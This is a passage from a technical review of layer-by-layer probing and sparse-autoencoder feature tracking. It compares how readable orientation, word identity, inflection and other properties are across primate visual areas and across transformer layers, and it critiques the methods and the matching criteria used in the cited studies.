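| V3 | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| V4 | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| TEO | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| TE | 59.9% | 59.4% |

All the scores were significantly above chance except the one for V3 in monkey R. Scores for three control areas outside the ventral stream were not above chance in either animal. Orientation therefore remains readable through the last stage, which contradicts the idea that the brain drops a simple feature once later areas have used it.

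However, both monkeys' scores were lower in TE than in V1, and the areas in between followed a different pattern in each animal. Comparisons between areas are also uncertain, because each fMRI measurement combines the activity of many neurons. In V1, the groups of neurons that prefer the same orientation are smaller than the measured volumes, so the V1 scores probably underestimate how well orientation could be read from individual neurons. An area with less orientation information but larger groups of similar neurons could get the same score as V1.

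### What the missing residual stream changes

Inception v3 and the six-layer network have no residual stream, so even a flat probe curve means that every layer has computed the feature again, and a rising curve may reflect a new feature at every layer. Version A, in which one exact write stays in the stream, doesn't apply directly to them. The position results show that networks can make a property more readable without a residual stream, but not what a transformer would do with a feature it could leave in place.

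The brain has no common vector to which every area adds its output either, though some signals may skip stages. Karami and colleagues sorted small volumes of IT by whether they responded to all three of faces, bodies and objects, or mainly to one. Those that responded to all three carried the most orientation information. Their activity also correlated more strongly with activity in V1 to V4, even while the screen was blank. The researchers suggest that these volumes act as hubs that receive information from early areas and distribute it within IT. If so, the orientation information in IT could come directly from an early area instead of being improved at each stage. But correlations between areas can't establish which way the information travels.

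They also ran a rough equivalent of reusing an early probe at a later layer. They trained a classifier on the most informative volumes in one area, then applied it to the later-area volumes whose activity correlated most with theirs. Of 15 pairs of areas, only V1 to V2 worked in both monkeys, with scores of 68.3% and 62.5%. The other pairs may have encoded orientation in different formats, or fMRI may have been too coarse to detect a shared format. The test is much cleaner in a residual network, because every layer uses the same coordinates and the experimenter doesn't have to guess which parts correspond.

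Finally, Karami and colleagues looked for orientation in convolutional networks that were trained to classify photographs and whose responses resemble those of the primate visual system. In the layer before the output, they measured how differently each unit responded to the two gratings. The average difference was 0.18 for units that responded to faces, bodies and objects, and 0.14 for units that responded to only one of these categories.

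So orientation still affects the last layers of these networks, but this measure can't show whether it has become easier to read. A network without noise always gives the same response to the same image, so any difference between its responses to two fixed gratings is enough for a perfect linear readout. A useful test would vary the gratings' position, contrast and stripe width, and fit a probe for orientation at every layer. Adding photographic backgrounds in a second round would show how much of any rise in accuracy across layers comes from separating the grating from its background.

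## Probing language models layer by layer

In a transformer, experimenters can fit the same kind of probe to the residual stream at every layer and compare the scores. An influential early example, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), studied BERT, an encoder, which is a transformer whose tokens can draw on the words both before and after them. It found that linguistic properties become available in roughly the order a linguist would expect: parts of speech first, then grammatical relations, then aspects of meaning such as which phrases refer to the same person. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this evidence and argued that the pattern is more complicated than an ordering by depth.

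The gating and consolidation accounts are both consistent with this order. They differ on what happens to a feature's readability in later layers, so testing them requires measuring readability at every layer.

### Word identity fades, inflection stays

Which word a token belongs to is about as low-level as a property can be, since the token's starting vector already encodes it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found that this information soon fades. They probed two Llama models at the last token of names and of words that span several tokens. Within the early layers, linear probes lost much of their ability to identify that token and the ones before it. (The "erasure" in the title is this loss inside the model, not an edit by an experimenter.)

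In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared word identity with inflection in 25 models and six languages. Word identity means the base form, so "walk" and "walked" count as the same word. Inflection means the grammatical form, such as plural, past or superlative, with eight categories in English. The English data contain 54,816 words of running text with 7,848 different base forms. At each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to the residual stream at each word's last token. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent at five depths.

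| Model and language | Property | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, English | Word identity | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, English | Word identity | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| | Inflection | 93.6 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | Word identity | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
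| | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Russian | Word identity | 31.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 69.6 |
| | Inflection | 85.0 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 95.4 |

In all 20 models with English results, word identity was harder to read at the end of the network than at the start. The score for inflection rose by between 0.9 and 7.3 points over the first quarter of every model, and by the last layer it had dropped slightly below its quarter-depth value. In 11 models, the quarter-depth score was the highest of the five. In seven of the other nine, later layers added at most 0.6 points. The other two were small models, GPT-2 Small and Goldfish, which gained 2.3 and 1.6 points. With about 9,800 test words, sampling error alone can easily produce a difference of a quarter of a point between two scores near 97%. Later layers therefore produce almost no detectable gain in accuracy,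 although the margin could still be growing without affecting scores this close to 100%.

Selectivity is a misleading guide to how much easier inflection becomes to read in deeper layers. In BERT Base, selectivity for inflection rises from 34.8 to 60.9 points over the depth of the network, but accuracy on inflection rises by only 1.7 points. The rest of the increase comes from the control task, where accuracy falls from 58.6% to 34.2% because the probe gets worse at recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo had the same cause.

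Selectivity for word identity stays close to zero in most models. Li and Subramani conclude that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. But a probe succeeds at the control task by recognising the word form, which is also nearly all it needs to identify the base form. Subtracting accuracy on the control task therefore removes most of what the probe is supposed to measure.

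#### Lost, or stored in another format?

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the linear probe's accuracy on word identity drops from 79.9% at a quarter of the depth to 61.0% at half, whereas the accuracy of a non-linear probe with one small hidden layer drops only from 95.9% to 90.1%. Most of the information that the linear probe loses is therefore still in the stream, in a form that a linear probe can't decode. But the non-linear scores don't reliably measure everything the stream contains. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the non-linear probe scored 7.5% and the linear one 53.0%, so something must have gone wrong in fitting the non-linear probe.

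Training contributes to the decline in how easily word identity can be read. When Li and Subramani probed copies of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B saved at different stages of pretraining, word identity was easiest to read in the earlier copies. They also point out that one task is harder than the other, with thousands of possible answers instead of eight, and that rare words cause most of the errors. If the residual stream became noisier with depth, accuracy would fall first on the harder task, so the contrast between the curves may exaggerate how differently the models treat the two properties.

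They also probed what the attention sublayers add to the stream. In the middle layers, probes on these outputs predicted word identity with only about 20% to 40% accuracy, but inflection with 70% or more. So attention keeps adding information about inflection long after the accuracy of the stream's inflection probe has levelled off. For version C to hold, in which later layers rewrite the feature, this information would have to be new to the stream. It probably repeats what is already there, because probes on the attention outputs were less accurate than probes on the stream at nearly every depth, and accuracy on the stream didn't improve.

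Inflection also stays linearly readable when other signals are much larger. Halfway through Qwen2.5 1.5B, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance in the activations, because a few entries reach values of around 8,000. The linear probe for inflection still scores 95.9% there.

### Fifty-eight properties of words

A cleaner test uses properties that the word alone determines. If the word is a single token, a later rise in linear readability can't come from attention bringing in the answer from other words. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) tested 58 such properties in five encoders and five decoders, which predict the next token and let each token draw only on earlier ones. Most of the properties come from psychological experiments, such as how concrete or pleasant people judge a word to be, when they learned it, and how quickly they recognise it. Others,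 such as frequency, come from large collections of text.

At each layer, the researchers fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalises large weights. They drew 4,000 words at a time from a list of 9,966 and always scored the probe on words left out of the fit. They obtained the activations for a word in three ways:

- from the word on its own
- from the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
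- as an average over 50 sentences from the web that contain the word

Isolated words gave sharper, later peaks than words in context. Context raised the median score by 0.112 and improved the score for every property. It also flattened the curves, so that the score stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak over large parts of a network. Later layers can therefore have added only a modest amount over that range. However, averaging over 50 sentences cancels whatever varies from one sentence to the next, including interference that would be present in a later layer's input. No token's residual stream contains that average, so the score overestimates what the model could read from a single sentence.

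#### Why the final layer never wins

No property peaked in the final layer of any model by their main measure, selectivity, which here is R-squared for the real values minus R-squared after shuffling the values among the words. The shuffled scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. R-squared is negative when the predictions for held-out words are worse than guessing the average. Subtracting a negative score raises selectivity, most of all at layers where the probe overfits. For instance, a layer with an R-squared of 0.50 and a shuffled score of −0.30 has a selectivity of 0.80, while a layer with 0.55 and −0.10 has a selectivity of only 0.65, although its probe makes better predictions.

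The late decline appears in decoders with or without the correction, but in encoders only with it. In decoders, the last fifth of the layers contains 0.86% of the best layers by selectivity and 0.52% by plain R-squared. In encoders, it contains 7.41% by selectivity but 29.66% by R-squared, which is more than the 20% expected if the best layers were spread evenly.

Frequency and similar properties peaked earlier than concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning. The order was broadly similar across models, with correlations above 0.30 between every pair of models and above 0.70 between some of the same type.

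A mid-network peak for concreteness means that linear information about concreteness grew after the first layer, but it doesn't show that later layers refined an existing feature. The early layers may not have computed one. The probe could also improve because the network computes correlated features, such as whether a word names an animal or a tool, which the probe can add up to predict concreteness. That would be version B. Tikhomirova and Wulff note that many of the properties they studied are correlated and that their analysis doesn't fully separate them.

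### Items, relations and analogies

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) chose properties that clearly differ in level. Bogdan first gave Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, short texts such as "An apple" and used linear classifiers to predict 20 properties of 300 objects, such as whether the object is edible. Later experiments tested relations between two items, such as whether an animal would eat a food, and analogies between two pairs, such as seed and tree compared with egg and chicken.

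Properties of single items were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12 and analogies in layers 10 to 15. After their peak, the scores for item properties fell, then rose again in the final layers. A model can hardly compute whether a deer would eat a leaf without information about both, so item properties are plausibly lower-level than relations in the circuit sense. If so, a low-level feature became harder to read around the depth where the model was using it, which is the opposite of what the consolidation account would predict.

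Some of the evidence is thin. Bogdan tested general relatedness on 60 word pairs and analogy on 50 analogies, though the activations have thousands of dimensions, and reports no control task.

#### Two peaks in a 70-billion-parameter model

In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each had two peaks, one in layers 12 to 16 and one in layers 25 to 33. The peaks were clearest in the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers, so they mostly show when the model writes information about a relation to the residual stream rather than how much of it the stream holds.

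One of Bogdan's suggestions is that the model first represents a relation locally, then updates it using information from the wider text. That would be a form of consolidation, although the relation is not a low-level feature. Another is that two hierarchies run in parallel. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The early peak is the one that needs explaining, because the second peak lies 31% to 41% of the way through the network, close to the small model's single peak at 29% to 43%.

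Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but the comparison involves only two models, and they differ in more than size.

In the later layers of the large model, attention outputs also seemed to alternate between carrying more and less information about relations. On average, each layer-to-layer change in accuracy had a correlation of −0.33 with the next change and almost none with later ones. Noise alone would produce a similar pattern, because an overestimate at one layer creates a rise followed by a fall. If each layer's score were a constant plus independent error, the correlation would be −0.5 between neighbouring changes and 0 between changes further apart. Better evidence for a real effect is that the same layers tended to score high or low in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31 between experiments in the large model but only 0.06 in the small one.

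Curves with several peaks may be common. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) tracked how well each layer's activations separate contrasting texts in 35 models, for seven concepts such as negation and sentiment, and often found more than one peak. However, the method has no significance threshold for what counts as a separate region, and the preprint's current version retracts some claims made in the first.

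### Properties of whole sentences

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) probed five decoders, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They read the residual stream at the last token of a sentence, because only that position can receive information from every word. Their probes for linguistic properties had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the layer-by-layer results show what a small non-linear probe can recover, which may differ from what a linear probe would recover.

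Two of the tasks concerned surface features of the sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 words it contained. The other three required the probe to detect two adjacent words in the wrong order, two clauses in the wrong order, or a random word in place of the original, as in "a sense of chalk and tranquility".

Sentence length became harder to recover with depth. Accuracy on word content dropped sharply after the first few layers and partly recovered later. The three defects became easier to detect up to the middle layers, after which accuracy mostly stayed level. Accuracy on shuffled labels stayed at chance throughout, so changes in the probe's ability to memorise don't explain any of these trends.

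The timing differed between models. Cheng and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe how the activations vary. In four of the models, this number began to peak around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. As in the other models, OPT's scores on the probes for defects levelled off within the peak, and its score for sentence length only began to drop significantly once the peak started. The gain in abstract information and the loss of surface information thus seem to belong to the same stage of processing, which occurs at different depths in different models.

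Linear probes for sentiment in film reviews and for toxic comments followed the same curve as the probes for defects. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model analyzes its input in a distinct phase rather than by gradual refinement, though they think later layers may keep refining the next-token prediction. The flat accuracy curves support this conclusion, but the probes' margins may have kept growing.

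Probe performance follows a similar curve for factual properties. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes to predict where places are and when events happened or people lived. The probes improved through roughly the first half of each model's layers, then levelled off.

### Four shapes of curve

| Shape | Examples | How the accounts explain it |
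|---|---|---|
| Rise, then plateau | Inflection in English, apart from a small late drop; defects in sentences; locations and dates | One write that stays in the stream (version A); later gains that accuracy can't show |
| Steady rise to the last layers | None of the language-model properties above; almost the whole curve for the board in Othello-GPT | Correlated higher-level features (version B); later layers rewriting the feature (version C) |
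| Fall | Word identity in BERT; sentence length | Later layers overwriting a feature (version A) |
| Fall, then recovery | Word content; item properties in Llama 3.2 3B; word identity in Gemma 2 2B | Neither account predicts it directly |

None of the language-model studies in the table found a low-level property that kept getting easier to read linearly over almost the whole network, as the board did in Othello-GPT. The difference would make sense if training makes a feature easier to read only while later layers still use it. Othello-GPT can use the board up to its last layers, but a language model can usually predict the next word without the exact length of a sentence or the form of an earlier word.

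A feature can become harder to read linearly because of overwriting, interference, or a change in its format. The non-linear probe's results for Qwen2.5 1.5B suggest a change in format.

The recoveries need a separate explanation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that word content returns because the model has to produce a specific word and so encodes lexical information again. Bogdan explains the late upturn for item properties similarly. After "An apple", for example, the model may predict words such as "tree" or "pie", and a probe could use these predictions to classify the object as edible. That would be a late instance of version B, because the model would have computed a new feature, its guess about the next word, that happens to correlate with the old one. Projecting out the directions the model uses to predict the next word would test this explanation.

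Recovery also seems to depend on the model family. In Li and Subramani's English results, word identity became easier to read by 1.9 to 12.4 points from halfway to three-quarters of the way through the network in all ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. It became harder to read over the same stretch in the other ten models, which include BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia. The families differ in architecture, size and training data, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

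### When the property is still under construction

When probe accuracy rises with depth, the network may be computing the property for the first time, as with an object's position in a cluttered photograph. In language models, this can take many layers because the information has to come from other tokens.

The Russian results for Qwen2.5 7B show how large this effect can be. The probe's accuracy on word identity rises from 31.5% at the start of the network to 96.0% a quarter of the way through. In Goldfish Russian, a small model trained only on Russian, accuracy starts at 89.6% and falls from there. The likely reason is that Qwen2.5 splits many Russian words into several tokens, and Li and Subramani probed only the last one. At the start of the network, that token often isn't enough to identify the word. Attention then copies in the earlier pieces, so the stream at that position contains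 the whole word. The probe therefore probably improves because information was added, not because the information already there became easier to read.

Place names raise the same problem, since many span several tokens that a model has to combine to recognise the name. The model then has to recall where the place is, and several layers may each contribute part of that knowledge. These two steps could account for the entire rise that Gurnee and Tegmark found.

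Part of the early rise for English inflection probably has a similar cause. The form "walk" can be a singular noun or a verb, and "put" can be present or past. The starting vector can't distinguish these uses, but attention to neighbouring words can. For "mice" or "happiest", the form alone identifies the inflection. Average probe accuracy over both kinds of word therefore starts high and rises a little, even if the network handles each word in a single step.

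Bogdan showed that a property's curve across layers can change with how far the information has to travel through the text. In one set of experiments, about 100 words of filler followed the original text, and the classifiers read the stream at the last word of the filler. They could still predict properties of items mentioned at the beginning, but their performance peaked in deeper layers. Putting the filler before the text made almost no difference.

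Besides choosing properties that a single token determines, experimenters can track single features with sparse autoencoders or crosscoders to find where each one begins.

### Words that give the answer away

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of dating a property's first computation too early. A probe can detect words that tend to occur with the property, and so score well above chance before the network has computed the property itself.

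Suppose half of a set of sentences are in the past tense and half are in the present, and "yesterday" appears in 40% of the past-tense sentences but in none of the present-tense ones. At a position that has received information about this word but not yet about the verb's tense, a probe can reach 70% accuracy by labeling every sentence with "yesterday" as past and the rest as present. If a later layer then computes the tense exactly, accuracy rises to 100%. Tense would seem partly readable early on and more readable with depth, although the network computed it only once. If several layers each make one more such word available, accuracy can rise smoothly.

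The same reliance on words can make a feature seem to decay. If 20% of sentences contain "yesterday" and the network's own tense signal is right for 90% of sentences at every layer, a probe that uses both gets every sentence with that word right and 90% of the rest, or 92% overall. Once the probe can no longer read the word, accuracy drops to 90%, even though the tense signal hasn't changed. Word identity does become harder to read with depth in most models, so a small late decline like the one for inflection may come from the loss of this extra evidence.

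One remedy is to balance the test sentences. If 40% of the present-tense sentences also contain "yesterday", as in "yesterday's bread is stale", the early probe's accuracy falls to 50%, but a probe that reads the tense itself is unaffected.

Standard test sets often lack this balance. Cheng and colleagues dropped three tasks, on tense, subject number and object number, because probes scored near the maximum at every layer. They suspected that the scores came from accidental correlations in the data. Shuffling the labels would not have exposed this problem, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the words that happen to correlate with them. Tense and number are among the simplest grammatical properties anyone has probed, so better-controlled versions of these tasks would be especially useful for studying consolidation.

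Two of Bogdan's experiments do control for telltale words. In the first, a classifier learned to judge whether an animal would eat a food from texts about herbivores and was then tested on carnivores, or the reverse. Herbivores eat leaves and carnivores don't, so a probe that had only learned to associate "leaf" with "yes" would fail. In the second, the valid and invalid analogies contained the same four words in a different order. Scores still peaked at layer 10 of 28 in the first experiment and slightly later in the second. Telltale words can't explain those peaks, but the rise before them is what we would expect if the model were working out the relation for the first time.

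## Following individual features from layer to layer

A probe refitted at every layer can use a different direction each time. If its accuracy is flat across layers, the feature may stay in one direction or move to a new one at every layer. To tell these cases apart, researchers track the directions that sparse autoencoders learn and check whether each one persists, grows stronger or is replaced by another.

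### One dictionary for all layers

An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained on a single layer, so the features learned at layer 5 aren't matched to those learned at layer 6. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training one autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers. Each layer's vector at each token is a separate training example, so any feature can be active at any layer. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 largest feature activations for each vector.

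Lawson and colleagues found that, over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers. But on a single prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", most were active at only one. The same feature appeared at different layers for different tokens. They had expected features to become active at some layer and stay active after it, as the gating account predicts.

To measure this, they treated a feature's activations at one token as a distribution over layers, where each layer's share is its activation divided by the total. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. They then divided the average variance for a single token by the feature's variance over all tokens. A feature that always switched on at the same layer and stayed on at constant strength would score 100%. The actual scores were roughly 1% to 10%. In a 12-layer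 model, a feature whose activity, summed over all tokens, is spread evenly across the layers would score 2% if it lasted two neighbouring layers at each token, and about 10% if it lasted four.

A feature might seem short-lived because its direction changes between layers. To test this, Lawson and colleagues applied a tuned lens, which uses a learned linear map for each layer to translate its residual stream into the last layer's format. Features then lasted slightly longer at single tokens, but the overall pattern did not change. However, the lens is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, so it may not align features that have little effect on the next word.

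The limit of 32 features can also make a feature seem to disappear while it is still present. The autoencoder receives standardised vectors, so a feature of fixed size can drop out of the top 32 as the stream grows, even though a linear probe could still read it. Some features may also persist in the part of the stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which was 8% to 11% of the variance in the Pythia models and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

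### Inherited or newly made

A feature that is present after a layer may have come from the earlier stream, from the layer's own attention and MLP outputs, or from both. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used separate autoencoders for these three sources. Each dictionary feature has a decoder direction, the direction it adds to the reconstructed vector. For a feature in the stream after a layer, they found the most similar decoder direction in each source, measured by cosine similarity, and classified the feature by the results:

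| Similarity to the earlier stream | Similarity to the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Inherited unchanged |
| High | High | Inherited, then processed by the layer |
| Low | High | Newly made by the layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

They checked these matches on four kinds of text in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, by recording which matched features were active along with the target. In the first six layers, many features had no active match or only one in the earlier stream. From about layer 16, more features came from the earlier stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. This fits the probe curves that level off around the middle of a network.

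Version C, in which later layers rewrite an existing feature, predicts the second row of the table. But an MLP that only amplifies the feature would produce the same similarities. The method also misses deletion, because Laptev and colleagues kept only the highest cosine, and a layer that cancels a feature writes in the opposite direction, where the cosine is −1.

They also removed matched features from the activations and measured how much the target feature fell. Removing one source had less effect when the target had other active sources. If the MLP had only amplified the feature in the earlier stream, removing that feature should have removed the MLP's contribution too. The smaller drop therefore suggests that the MLP or attention used other information. This evidence is weak, because removing one dictionary direction may leave some of the original feature behind, and the MLP could restore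 the feature from what remains.

### How long features last depends on the match

Features in different layers can also be matched by when they are active, rather than by their directions. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) recorded feature activations in GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a feature in the next layer. One feature for the word "panic" met this criterion at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. But at each step, more than half of all features had no such match, and the share reached 80% in later layers.

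Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the same model and family of autoencoders but matched features by decoder direction. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.3, about three times the average for random pairs. At the first step, 86.8% of layer-0 features had no match, the largest share at any step. Only 16.0% had none at the next step, and later steps preserved 60% to 70% of features. Matching features by their activations instead makes the later steps look worst.

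Cho and colleagues focused mainly on features that respond to a single word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, 91% of these were in layer 0, which fits the finding that word identity becomes harder for linear probes to read with depth. The single-word features still persisted better than others. Their persistence scores averaged 10.7 standard deviations above the baseline, compared with 4.0 for other features. Cho and colleagues also compared automatically written descriptions of matched features. The similarity was 0.68 for the most persistent pairs and 0.16 for the comparison group, so features that matched strongly in direction usually had similar meanings.

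The shortest feature lifetimes were in Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of gene activity in about 30 million cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an autoencoder on each of Geneformer's 18 layers. Only 2% to 3% of features had a match in the next layer, at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. Of the 4,608 features in layer 0, 114 had a match in layer 1, ten in layer 8 and none from layer 12 on.

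Yet Kendiukhov found that nearly every feature had a partner five or six layers later. Two features counted as partners if they were active together at least eight times as often as chance would predict.

| Model | Criterion for a match | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Balcells and colleagues) | Correlation of activations at least 0.95, next layer | Under half; about 20% in later layers |
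| GPT-2 small (Cho and colleagues) | Cosine above 0.3, next layer | 13% at the first step, 84% at the second, then 60–70% |
| Gemma 2 2B (Cho and colleagues) | Cosine above 0.3, next layer | 17% at the first step, 48% at the second, over 95% in later layers |
| Geneformer (Kendiukhov) | Cosine above 0.7, next layer | 2–3% |
| Geneformer (Kendiukhov) | Active together at least eight times as often as chance, five or six layers later | 97.4–99.8% |

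Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer. The low cosine similarities are compatible with this, but they would also be low if the same content moved to new directions. The high figure in the last row is not evidence that features persist, because each feature needed only one partner among thousands of candidates, and two different features that respond to the same gene would count as partners.

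### Why information can outlive a dictionary feature

A feature's direction can change without any loss of information. Suppose the stream contains a feature with strength v along a unit vector w. An MLP then reads v and adds v·u to the stream, where u is perpendicular to w. The feature now lies along w + u. If u is as long as w, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0.71, barely above Kendiukhov's threshold. If u is twice as long, the similarity is 0.45 and the match fails. In both cases, projecting the stream onto w still gives exactly v, so even a probe fitted before the MLP would work equally well after it.

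*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives an extreme example of a dictionary failing because of a change in direction, although it compares copies of a network instead of layers. An autoencoder trained on one copy of a small transformer reconstructed the activations of copies with other random seeds worse than a constant prediction would. After a single rotation of each copy's activations, the same autoencoder explained 97.6% to 99.0% of their variance. A linear probe can compensate exactly for a rotation, so the rotation doesn't reduce its accuracy. These scores don't prove that individual features line up, because random noise with the same averages and covariances scored 94% to 98%.

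Dictionaries at different layers also divide the same information differently. Balcells and colleagues found a feature in layer 2 that responded to the word "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific texts, and a related one in layer 4 that responded only to evidence in court cases. Suppose a rare feature splits into three equally common ones that are never active together. Each has a correlation of about 0.58 with the original, so none would pass a threshold of 0.95. But their sum equals the original feature exactly, and a linear probe can compute that sum.

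Balcells and colleagues tested whether features that vanish from one layer to the next survive in the part of the next layer's stream that its autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They projected this error onto the old feature's direction and found no sign of the feature. They suggest that such features no longer exist in later layers, possibly because they split or merged. But if a feature has split, the autoencoder reconstructs its information through the new features and may leave none in the error, so the test doesn't show that the information is gone.

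A strict threshold can make an improved feature look like a lost one. In the earlier example, adding an equally good and independent readout to one with d' = 2 raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. But the old and new values have a correlation of only 0.87, so under Balcells and colleagues' criterion this would count as one feature disappearing and another appearing. Matching by activations is therefore biased against the consolidation account, because the more a layer corrects a feature, the less the corrected values resemble the old ones. Matching by direction avoids this bias if the correction lies along the feature's own direction, but it can't detect the correction.

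Some turnover comes from the autoencoders themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that dictionaries differ even when the layer and data are the same. A fair baseline for turnover between layers is therefore the turnover between two autoencoders trained on the same layer. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which pairs features between layers one to one, also found that accurate matching was harder once an autoencoder used more than 100 features at a time.

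#### Ancestors that point elsewhere

Matching by direction also misses many cases in which one feature affects another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for triples of a feature in the residual stream before a layer, a feature in the layer's MLP output and a feature in the stream afterwards. At tokens where the first two were active, they removed the MLP feature and checked whether the later one changed by at least two standard deviations. In Pythia-160M, 38,125 triples passed this test between layers 7 and 8. In 88.0% of them, neither of the earlier features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one. Even with a threshold of 0.4, matching by direction would have missed 62.1%.

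In Gemma 3 4B the shares were lower, at 53.6% and 18.9%, but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples in that model. Some of the effects in Pythia may also come from the autoencoder. It keeps a fixed number of features per token, so removing one contribution can change which other features it keeps.

To find candidate triples, Droste and colleagues first encoded the later stream with and without the MLP's contribution and took the difference in each feature's activation. The same comparison could test version C when a feature represents a property with known labels, by checking whether its activation predicts the label better with the MLP's contribution than without it. Droste and colleagues did not compare the features with labelled properties.

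### Predicting a later feature from an earlier stream

One can avoid most of these matching problems by fitting a linear map between layers, since such a map can undo rotations and recombine split features. In *Activation Transport Operators* (2025), Szablewski and Masiak tested this in Gemma 2 2B. If x is the stream at one token, they predicted the stream k layers later at the same token as

T·x + b

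where T is a matrix and b a vector, both fitted to many examples. They then projected the predicted and the real vector onto a later feature's decoder direction and calculated R-squared between the two projections.

If R-squared is 1, a linear probe on the stream k layers earlier can already recover the later feature's exact values. Version A predicts this for a feature that the network has already written. An R-squared below 1 is harder to interpret, because the layers in between may have corrected the feature, computed it for the first time or added interference along its direction.

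Many features at layer 10 scored above 0.95 when the map started one or four layers earlier, and the number fell as the distance grew. At layer 20, fewer features had high scores, even over short distances. Laptev and colleagues found that more features came from the earlier stream alone in the last ten layers of the same model. These results seem to conflict, but they can both be correct, because a feature can keep its direction and still be active at the next layer while other writes change its exact values.

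Szablewski and Masiak suggest that the stream fills up, so later layers delete old information to make room for new features. Their measurement can't establish this, because it shows how much of a later feature comes from the earlier stream. Testing whether an earlier feature survives would require predicting it from the later stream, as a linear probe does.

They also estimated how many of the stream's 2,304 dimensions take part in linear transport to layer 10. The estimates were 2,198 for one layer, 1,453 for seven layers and 1,291 for ten. The formula is

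(Σ ρ²)² / Σ (ρ²)²

where each ρ is the correlation between a direction in the earlier stream and its best-matched direction in the later one. If every ρ² were 0.5, the formula would give 2,304, just as it would if every ρ² were 1. It therefore measures how evenly the predictable part is spread over the dimensions, and a high number doesn't mean that the map predicts those dimensions accurately.

Testing the model's output shows more clearly how much the linear map preserves. Szablewski and Masiak replaced the stream at five of 256 positions with the predicted vectors and measured how much worse the model predicted text. When the map covered fewer than five layers, the damage was below 1.2% of the damage from setting the same vectors to zero. For ten layers, it was 7.1%. They tested only one model. They also tested only maps from a token's own earlier stream, so anything that attention brought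 in from other tokens counts as a failure of linear transport.

#### Why adjacent layers look almost linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, found that the mapping from one layer's residual stream to the next is close to linear in many language models. The mapping is less linear when only what the layer adds to the stream is considered.

The residual connection explains much of this. Suppose a layer adds a vector that is one-tenth as long as the stream and uncorrelated with it. Copying the old stream then explains 1/1.01, or about 99%, of the new stream's variance, even if the added vector is a highly non-linear function of the input. The score can be much lower for predicting only the added vector, because the copied part no longer counts.

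Consolidation can therefore still occur when a step is nearly linear. A correction to the wheel feature could lie entirely within the remaining 1% of the variance and still raise a wheel probe's accuracy considerably. Scores for individual features are more informative than a score for the whole stream, in which a large, easily copied component can hide a poor prediction for a small feature.

### Features written over many layers

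Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders treat a feature that several layers write as one item from the start. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder gives each feature one activation per token and a separate decoder direction for each layer. It reconstructs the stream at layer l as

f1·W1(l) + f2·W2(l) + ...

where f1 and f2 are the activations and W1(l) and W2(l) are the features' directions at that layer. The direction can turn and its length can change with depth, so rotation and amplification don't split the feature in two. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) notes that separate autoencoders for each layer are also expensive to train.

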